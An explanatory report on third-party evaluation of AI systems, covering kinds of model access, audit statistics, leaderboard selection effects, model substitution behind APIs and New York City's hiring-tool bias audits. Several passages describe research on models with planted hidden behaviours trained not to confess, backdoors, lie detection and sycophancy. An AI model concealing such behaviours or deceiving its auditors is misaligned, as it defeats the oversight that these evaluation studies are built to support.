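# Third-Party AI Evaluation: What Data Evaluators Need and Who Controls Access to It

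## What an outside evaluator needs and who holds it

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing or auditing of an AI system by someone outside both the company that built it and the customers who use it. These systems include software that ranks job applicants, algorithms that order social media posts, and frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Regulators and the public want outsiders to do this work because developers have an interest in good results. The developer, called the vendor in hiring and the platform in social media, also controls most of what the outsider needs. Evaluators of frontier models can often only send queries, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes even that access as "dependent on developer discretion".

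Take one of the simplest questions an evaluator can ask: does this system treat two groups differently? Suppose the system reads job applications and recommends some people for interview. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the distance between the system's average output for one group and its average output for the other:

gap = | average output for group A − average output for group B |

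If the software recommends 60% of the men and 45% of the women, the gap is 0.15. Getting those percentages is harder than calculating the gap.

The evaluator needs the version of the system that job applicants face, or at least its outputs, and the developer holds both. The evaluator also needs records of the real applicants the system processed, because a test on invented applicants doesn't show how the software treats real ones. The developer or the employer who bought the software holds those records. The evaluator also needs to know the applicants' sex, race and age, and perhaps how they later did in the job. The employer may hold some of this information and the applicants know most of it, but sometimes nobody has recorded it. Evaluators also need time. They can study a product already on the market for as long as their funding lasts, but the developer decides when and for how long they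 can test an unreleased model.

Finally, evaluators need freedom to publish, which usually depends on a contract. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The month before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days.

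### Four kinds of access

"Access" to a system can mean very different things. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows three terms for kinds of access from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box".

| Kind of access | What the evaluator can do | A finding it makes possible | A finding it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | This input produces a harmful answer | No input produces a harmful answer |
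| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities a model gives to its possible next words | How likely a rare answer is, without waiting for it to turn up | That the model lacks an ability which retraining could bring back |
| White-box | Inspect the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) and its internal activity, and retrain it for testing | A few training examples are enough to revive a dangerous ability | That the training data held no illegal material |
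| Outside-the-box | Read training data, documents, usage logs and internal test results, and interview staff | A bias in the system goes back to a flaw in its training data | How the system responds to an input nobody has tried |

Each of the first three kinds of access includes those above it in the table, so white-box access includes the other two. Outside-the-box access is separate. An evaluator can have all of a model's parameters without knowing what went into its training, or the reverse. Researchers who audited widely used training datasets, without using a model, found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

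Researchers disagree on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues classify retraining as white-box, while other authors classify retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. A reader therefore can't tell from the phrase "grey-box access" alone whether the evaluator could retrain the model.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying an AI system and studying its outputs is not enough for an audit, for five reasons. A system has far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and will miss unusual failures such as backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). Auditors cannot use queries to test the parts of a system separately, such as the model and the filter that screens its answers. The results depend on who wrote the queries, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the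 outputs to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations of individual decisions are often misleading when they are based on outputs alone. Finally, a list of failures gives engineers little help in fixing them.

Inside access makes some of this work easier. An auditor who can see how each small change to an input affects the output can calculate an attack instead of searching for one. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, and then applying them to the closed models.

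The more important gain from access to a model's internal activity is evidence that something is absent. One example is sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's opinions. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect cases in which the model did not pander. If a second program cannot predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has much better grounds for saying that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

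Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, called all five points wrong in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. On three of them, though, she accepts the fact and denies that it is a flaw. She agrees that queries cannot show which component failed, but argues that an audit exists to decide whether something is going wrong, and that locating the fault is a job for the people who fix it. In her view, an auditor who also did the fixing would have an incentive to find fixable problems. She thinks explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense, so she does not mind losing them. She also does not care how a system reasons, as long as it consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests.

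She writes that she uses all the historical data she can get rather than guessing at inputs, so she sees how the system treated actual people.

This is a good answer, but it relies on records of how a system treated real people. These are deployment data, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box rather than black-box access. O'Neil gets them from companies that provide them or follow her instructions, or through regulators and enforcement agencies that insist. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, since neither would accept query access alone. Relying on these records also gives her method a weakness she does not discuss in the post. If the company picks which records to hand over, a careful analysis of them can still give the wrong answer.

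Some of the disagreement can be tested by experiment. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, or "probes", to act as auditors. They varied how much of the system's internals each probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was, and measured how well it did on three tasks.

The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap of 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes. The results support O'Neil's position. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large probes, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information and the auditor just has too few of them.

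In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the system's response to a different input, chosen to flip the decision and still look plausible. The probe had to detect these switches, and Goyal and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no decision stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Adding internal signals raised the average to roughly 0.7. O'Neil's claim that consistently passing the tests is enough assumes that the auditor receives the system's real answers. A black-box auditor who gets those answers through the developer may have no way to check that they are real.

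Both of these tasks used toy systems with five input features and synthetic data, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size. The third task used real language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and tested whether a probe could recognise when a reply was a lie. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the model's internals scored 0.90. A probe with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. White-box access therefore helped with the types of lie used in training, but on other types, probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.67, and on one type they did no better than chance.

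*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for white-box access. The study planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each of 56 language models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator using ordinary chat found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% and was black-box. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped on some models and had no effect on others, and one of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered success to 22.3%.

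The black-box gains came mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, where the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared when those models also had the tougher of two kinds of training against confession. The winning black-box tool also needs the model to continue plain text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, so the developer has to grant extra access. A stronger investigator might also get more out of the internal tools. Still, these results give reason to doubt that white-box access automatically makes an audit better.

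O'Neil seems right, then, about harms that show up in outcomes and have already happened to identifiable people, such as discrimination in hiring, provided the records are complete. Casper and colleagues are right about harms that have not happened yet, which is the situation for every model before release. They are also right about failures too rare for queries to find and about developers who might tamper with the answers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between the two. They argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, and suggest deciding how much more to give by treating the audit as a test of a stated hypothesis. An auditor testing the hypothesis "the gap is below 0.05" needs records, while one testing "this model contains no backdoor" needs access to the model's internals and may still be unable to settle the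 question.

### Information and time

An evaluator with deep access to a model can still misjudge it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people tend to lump together: access to the model, information about the model, and time. Information here means what the developer knows about the model's training data, the set-up in which it will run, the developer's own tests and their results, and the model's safeguards. The paper also proposes three access levels matched to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

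An evaluator with too little information can understate or overstate a model's risk. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin. It may be unable to, or its system prompt (the standing instructions the developer places before every conversation) may contain an instruction to refuse. An evaluator who cannot see the prompt cannot tell which, and may report that the model is incapable when it would answer if someone found a way around the instruction. An evaluator who tests a version without safeguards, and does not know about the filters on the released product, may overstate the risk to the public.

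Evaluators also need enough time. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious problems. Writing new tests, building the software that lets a model use tools, and re-running tests that broke all take longer. When a test fails because the evaluator's software crashed, the model looks less capable than it is, and a danger can go unnoticed. Evaluators need time to repeat alarming results too, because a single result may be a fluke.

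The EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. During a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one the public gets.

Charnock and colleagues do not regard the three resources as substitutes, because more of one only partly makes up for less of another. An evaluator who sees the model's word probabilities needs fewer repeated runs to reach a firm estimate, which saves days. But an evaluator with only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of documents, and no number of documents will reveal a backdoor that shows only in the model's internal activity.

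### Why developers hold back

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Usage logs contain what people typed, often about their health, work or families, and those people never agreed to let an auditor read it. Access can also expose trade secrets. Even the word probabilities available through grey-box access can be enough for an outsider to work out a model's internal dimensions. Reuters found the companies worried that evaluators' staff working inside one laboratory would carry its methods to a rival, and one measure under discussion was a ban on working inside two at once.

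The worst case for a developer is theft of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk in outside evaluation. Besides theft, they include someone rebuilding a model's abilities from its outputs, tampering with the model, and login credentials that fall into the wrong hands or still work after the evaluation ends. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert worked with 39 experts on the list and wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

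Evaluators of dangerous abilities often ask for a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, which a malicious evaluator could use for a cyberattack. Guarding against misuse and related risks takes staff time, and the employees who know how to set up the precautions tend to be busy.

Casper and colleagues think most of the risk of leaks is manageable. Auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers, so the parameters stay there, or work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear plants. Secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer that run agreed code on data neither side can read, may eventually help too. Casper and colleagues also point out that developers constantly hire researchers from one another, so a company's own staff may be a bigger source of leaks than its auditors.

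But they name another motive, the concern that deeper access could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to embarrassment or lawsuits. An outsider cannot tell whether a refusal protects a trade secret or a bad result. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can also overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

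An outsider can rarely settle what a company's motive was. Who held which powers over an evaluation is easier to establish, and five questions usually bring it out:

1. Who chose the data? If the company picked the records, the test cases or the model version, the findings hold for that selection and perhaps for nothing else.
2. Who set the scope? An evaluator can answer every agreed question correctly while the important one stays off the list.
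3. Who could check completeness? Selective disclosure, where the examined party shows only part of the relevant evidence, is hard to see from inside the evidence. Someone other than the supplier has to be able to test whether anything is missing.
4. Who could block publication? The power to redact or delay a report can shape it before anyone uses that power, because evaluators may want to be invited back.
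5. What followed a refusal? If a company can say no to a request and lose nothing by it, no fine, no delayed release, not even a line in the published report, then the evaluator had only what the company was willing to give.

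## How the choice of data or model version changes a result

An honest, competent evaluator can still publish a wrong number if the error arose before the analysis began. A filter may have removed some kinds of records more often than others. A company may have tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. The evaluator may have tested a different system from the one the public uses. Simple invented examples show how large these errors can be.

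### Filtered records

Suppose an AI system has caused 1,000 incidents, half overt and half covert. Transcripts of overt incidents usually contain telltale words such as "bypass", but transcripts of covert ones usually don't. The company searches its logs for such words and finds 90% of the overt incidents and 20% of the covert ones. The evaluator therefore receives 450 overt and 100 covert incidents and correctly calculates that 18% of them are covert, although the share among all 1,000 incidents is 50%.

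A search of 100,000 incidents would also return 18%, so more data of the same kind would not help. An evaluator who knew the two catch rates could correct the counts by dividing each by its rate, which gives 500 for both (450/0.9 and 100/0.2). But to learn the rates, someone has to find incidents that the search missed. If the 450 missed incidents are among a million ordinary conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain, on average, fewer than one. Companies still have reason to search by keyword, because nobody has time to read everything. OpenAI did so to select transcripts for the outside investigation of its Hugging Face incident.

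Some filters respond to the evaluator. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Outsiders can search the adverts on Meta's platforms through its Ad Library. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The deletions helped users a little, but the regulators could no longer tell from their searches how many scams remained under other words.

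Filtering is especially dangerous when the evaluator finds nothing wrong. Suppose an evaluator reads 300 records and all are clean. If the true failure rate is p and the records are independent random draws, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Medical researchers use a shortcut, the "rule of three": after n clean cases, the upper limit is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise drug studies, recommends the rule for samples above 30. It also tells them to ask how thoroughly the studies looked for harm.

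The rule fails if the records are not a random sample. In another invented example, 4% of all records contain a failure, and a filter removes 95% of the failures before the evaluator draws a sample. Failures then make up only 0.2% of the remaining records. The evaluator has a 54% chance of reading 300 clean records and reporting an upper limit of 1%, when the real rate is 4%. Drug safety has a similar problem with spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients choose to send in. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

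### The best of many versions

Companies can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on its own random set of 500 questions. Chance alone will spread the scores around 70% with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so if the company publishes only that score, readers will see about 73%.

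All ten tests were fair, and the extra three points are entirely due to luck. Testing more versions increases the excess, but ever more slowly, from 1.87 standard deviations for 20 versions to 2.25 for 50. The excess would be smaller if all the versions answered the same questions, because some of the luck would then affect all their scores in the same way.

A dispute of this kind arose over Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested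 many versions privately and published only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and the study grew out of its experience of submitting them.

The study gives inconsistent estimates of how much private testing helps. Its summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. In a real experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

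Arena replied that the size of the gain in the simulation depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that they had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. It added that the difference between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. It also said that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024.

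Arena seems to be closer on the size of the effect. The margins of error around the identical copies were about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 if they are the usual 95% margins. With that much noise, the highest score among ten equally good versions would exceed their true score by about 16 points on average, and the highest among 27 by about 21. But calling the difference noise doesn't answer the complaint that companies can publish the luckiest of several noisy scores. An excess of 16 to 21 points also matters, because four models stood within the 17 points between the copies. When the versions really differ, part of the gain is real, because the company has found a version that Arena's voters like better.

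Fresh votes remove the bias because they played no part in choosing which version to release. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough fresh votes after release. Companies may still test several versions, withdraw them and receive the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on retracting scores and a public limit on the number of private versions, for example three at a time.

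Even if every company published every score, the top score on a leaderboard would still be too high, because ranking noisy scores puts lucky models first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this excess for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 models on its leaderboard. They drew thousands of random subsets of the tasks, ranked the models on each, and measured how far the top model's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full test. After scaling for the size of the subsets, they estimated the excess for the two tied leaders at 0.9 percentage points, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. This correction is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

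The method assumes the tasks are drawn independently from one pool. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

### A different system for the auditor

The Arena dispute was also about which version of a model people were voting on. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but users who tried it found it less impressive than its rank. According to the 404 Media report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may be because the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one users could get. When Arena lists a model shortly before its general release, it now requires written confirmation that the listed and released versions are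 identical.

Researchers call it "fairwashing" when a company makes an unfair system look fair. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues used the word for misleading explanations, where a company keeps its unfair model but presents a simpler, fair-looking one to explain its decisions. Researchers now also use it for companies that change their answers during an audit.

Changing the answers takes little effort. Take the invented hiring software that recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, and suppose that an auditor submits 200 men and 200 women and tolerates a gap of 0.05. A company that recognises the audit can switch 20 women from "no" to "yes". That raises the women's rate to 55%, and the software passes. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company must change at least

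(true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

answers. To hide an excess of 0.01 in this audit, it would need to change only two answers out of 400.

An auditor can guard against a company changing its system's answers by mixing in check questions whose real answers she already knows, perhaps from asking them through the public product. If the company changes m of n answers and cannot recognise the k check questions, she catches it with a probability of about 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. With ten check questions and about 400 answers in total, that probability is 40% if the company changes 20 answers but only 5% if it changes two.

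She could also compare the answers with reference data showing what an accurate system would say. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, proved that this is useless if the company knows the data, because it can submit answers that are both fair and close enough to the reference, as long as such answers exist. Secret reference data work better, but in experiments with census records and celebrity photographs, manipulation could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the audits grew from 100 to 5,000 questions, the gap that a company could hide without detection fell to zero in only one of four set-ups, which involved the easy task of recognising smiles.

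Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit questions instead. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the company labels all of them and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random sample, using a cryptographic method that hides the sample from the company. A company that wants to cheat therefore has to falsify answers across the whole set. In tests on three datasets, the calculated chance of catching a cheating company often roughly doubled.

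This doubling is probably an overestimate. The chance of detection depends on the share of answers changed. A larger set contains more cases as well as more changes, so the share rises only because the company doesn't know which cases will count and has to over-correct. The formula behind the comparison gives an over-correction large enough to pass with a chosen probability, but a smaller one might be enough. The method also still relies on check questions. In one dataset, where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 check questions.

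A company can also change its model after an audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how unfair the new model could be if it still had to give the same answers on every audited case. In an invented example, the certified model recommends half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women. The company could widen the gap by changing the answers for the 500 rejected men and the 500 recommended women. An auditor who could check 400 people would do best to choose them all from those 1,000, but the company could still change the other 600 answers and open a gap of 0.6. This assumes a model flexible enough to memorise any pattern of answers. The ordinary classifiers that Verma and colleagues tried produced smaller gaps. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that no method of choosing which cases to check beats random sampling when the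 company's models are flexible enough.

### Substituted models behind an interface

Evaluators often reach a language model through an API, which takes in text and returns the model's reply. The company running the API may not have developed the model, and it can save money by serving something cheaper. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared replies from 31 such services for Meta's Llama models with replies from the parameters Meta had published. In 11 cases the difference was too large to attribute to chance. That result alone doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model, because compressing it or handling its settings differently also changes the replies.

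This ambiguity makes partial substitution hard to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the same kind of test did no better than chance when a compressed model wrote only 20% of the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, corrects for honest variation before looking for substituted replies. The auditor runs her own copy of the named model to measure how surprising each reply is, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the replies that still look out of place.

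When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, this test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that appeared honest. But in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test almost never detected it, even with 400 requests. The test also requires the model's parameters, so auditors can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

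Evidence suggests that some published research on closed models used substitutes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 academic papers that had used unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They tested 24 models sold by three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check that identifies a model from its style of answering. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. It is not known how many of the 187 papers contain wrong results.

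### Deliberate and innocent selection

Readers cannot tell from any of these numbers what anyone intended. Zhang and colleagues say that their checks do not establish a reseller's intent, and Cai and colleagues note that a provider may reroute requests because one model is overloaded. A researcher who reports 37% as Gemini's score is wrong by the same amount whatever the reason for the rerouting. The hypothetical keyword search returns 18% whether an engineer chose the words in a hurry or knew which incidents they would miss. If ten laboratories each tested one of the ten equally good models and journalists reported only the highest score, that score would be three points too high, just as it was when one company hid the other nine.

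Intent affects whether an evaluator can correct the error. An unintentional filter usually stays the same, so she can measure what it leaves out and adjust for it. A company that deliberately selects what she sees can adapt to her checks. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions and sends only those to the real model. Repeating the benchmark won't reveal the substitution, because each run correctly scores a model that other users rarely reach.

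## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require outside bias audits of commercial algorithms. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law in July 2023. The rules specify the formulas auditors must use but leave most choices about the data to the companies.

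### Who needs an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The department's rule limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law therefore doesn't cover software if the recruiter gives equal weight to its score and to her own reading of the application.

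In practice, employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision about coverage. Wright and colleagues pointed out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Groves and colleagues found evidence in *Auditing Work* (2024) that software vendors had lobbied the city for narrower definitions. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the word "substantially" because they expected employers to use it to exempt themselves.

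A covered employer must make sure its hiring tool is audited. The vendor has no such duty, although it may commission an audit for its customers to rely on. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or license auditors.

Before using the software, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data and, for each group, the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the software. It does not have to send the audit to the city.

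Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation. There is no penalty for a bad audit result, so an employer can publish it and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The formulas

If the software selects people, the auditor calculates two numbers for each group:

selection rate = people in the group who advance / people in the group who applied

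impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If the software gives scores, a scoring rate takes the place of the selection rate:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample / people in the group

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, but most discussion of the audits uses 0.8.

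The scoring rate can miss a large disparity. Suppose software scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores, and 150 of them come from group A, then 15% of group A and 5% of group B get interviews, a ratio of 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of the median because employers set their own cut-off scores. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation.

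### Pooled, invented and missing records

An auditor can also apply the correct formula to the wrong people's records. In this invented example, an employer's own records give an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The auditor then adds records from other employers that use the same software.

| Records | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for group B |
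|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Other employers | 4,000 of 10,000 (40%) | 3,120 of 8,000 (39%) | 0.975 |
| All together | 4,400 of 11,000 (40%) | 3,360 of 8,800 (38.2%) | 0.95 |

The employer supplied one eleventh of the records, so its ratio has a weight of one eleventh in the pooled ratio: (0.75 + 10 × 0.975) / 11 ≈ 0.95. With the same mix of applicants, the employer would have to supply about 78% of the records before the pooled ratio fell below 0.8. A member of group B who reads 0.95 on this employer's website therefore learns very little about her chances there.

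Pooling employers' data can also create a disparity that no single employer has. Suppose one employer has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and selects half of each group. Another has 100 applicants from A and 900 from B, and selects a tenth of each. The pooled selection rates are 46% for A and 14% for B, an impact ratio of 0.30.

Under the city's rules, an employer may rely on an audit of multiple employers' pooled records if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the software before. The rules set no minimum for how much of the data must come from that employer, and the employers in a pool need not be hiring for the same type of job. Employers may also limit the records to a region or a period, though the department tells them in its guidance to explain why.

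The rules normally require audits to use records of real applicants. An auditor may use "test data", meaning any other data, if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has not defined that phrase and leaves the judgement to the auditor. It has also set no standards for test data, although the published summary must explain where they came from and why the auditor used them. An employer with three years of adequate records may not use test data. An employer that has never asked applicants for their race or sex may have no adequate records, in which case the department's guidance permits test data or other employers' records.

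Auditors must leave applicants of unknown race or sex out of the calculations and report how many there were. They may not guess the missing information, for example from names. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make. If a group has N known applicants, of whom S advanced, and x people are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between

S / (N + x) and (S + x) / (N + x)

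The lower limit assumes that all the people whose race or sex is unknown belong to the group and did not advance, and the upper limit that they all belong to it and advanced. The department's illustration of an audit shows how wide this range can be. In that example, 170 of 390 Black applicants advance, for an impact ratio of 0.84, and the race or sex of 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Black and none advanced, 27% of Black applicants would have advanced, for a ratio of 0.51. If all 250 were Black and advanced, the rate would be 66%, higher than any other group's. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who follows the rules reports only the 0.84 and the count of 250, so readers have to calculate the range themselves.

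### What auditors could get

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Many described trouble getting data from vendors and employers. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records. One auditor said getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance and described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors kept them from getting necessary data.

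Some employers had never collected demographic data. One auditor described clients who did not record ethnicity or gender because the information was sensitive, then claimed their hiring could not be biased. Another client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Auditors also told the researchers that others in the field were still inferring race and gender from names, despite the ban on doing so.

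Other employers had the records but were slow to share them. One auditor said some clients were "frugal" with data at first and gave full access once the early results showed a problem. Another recalled clients responding to a bad result with "we must have given you the wrong data". An employer whose first batch happens to look good has no such reason to supply more, so even without dishonesty the published results will be better than the full records would justify.

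An auditor could also easily cheat by choosing favorable records. The auditor who had trouble with vendors said the city's guidance hardly mentions how to sample records, and that in bad faith "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviews do not show how often anyone does this. The rules would not expose it, because nobody outside the employer, the vendor and the auditor sees the full records.

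The same auditor objected to the impact ratio itself. In traditional analyses of discrimination, the analyst chooses which groups to compare before seeing the data. Local Law 144 instead compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, which is known only after the results are in. If a small group has the highest rate by chance, every other group's ratio falls. Auditors may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which reduces this problem, but then the audit doesn't show how the smallest groups compare with the others.

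### Who counts as an auditor

Groves and colleagues interviewed people who prepared companies for audits, carried out audits, advised on how to fix what audits found, or certified that others had done audits properly. Several did more than one of these jobs.

The interviewees disagreed about whether one person should both audit and advise. Some saw no conflict. One said that working closely with clients to improve their data was necessary because better data made for a better audit. Two thought an auditor should only give a grade, and declined to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. These two also found that preparing clients for audits paid better than helping them through the audits. Others pointed to financial auditing, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids independent auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit. Local Law 144 has no such ban,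 so an auditor may depend on a client for future consulting work. O'Neil argued that auditors should not fix the problems they find because of this kind of incentive.

Interviewees reported that some employers had used another department of the same company for early audits and called it independent. The city's final rule excludes anyone with an employment relationship with the employer from serving as an independent auditor, so these audits appear to break it. However, nobody checks an auditor's independence in advance.

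### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for the required documents as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

These are not rates of compliance among employers who are covered, because no outsider knows which employers those are. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, and listed seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

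- The employer uses no such software.
- It uses some but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its software is out of scope.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has an audit and has decided that publishing it is too risky.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are violations and others are legal, but they look the same on the employer's website. Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring such a case.

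Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, and suggest that employers' discretion may be the reason. An employer with a poor result can reduce the weight it gives the software, decide that the law no longer applies and publish nothing. The published audits would then look good even if the software in general use did not.

### What the published audits contain

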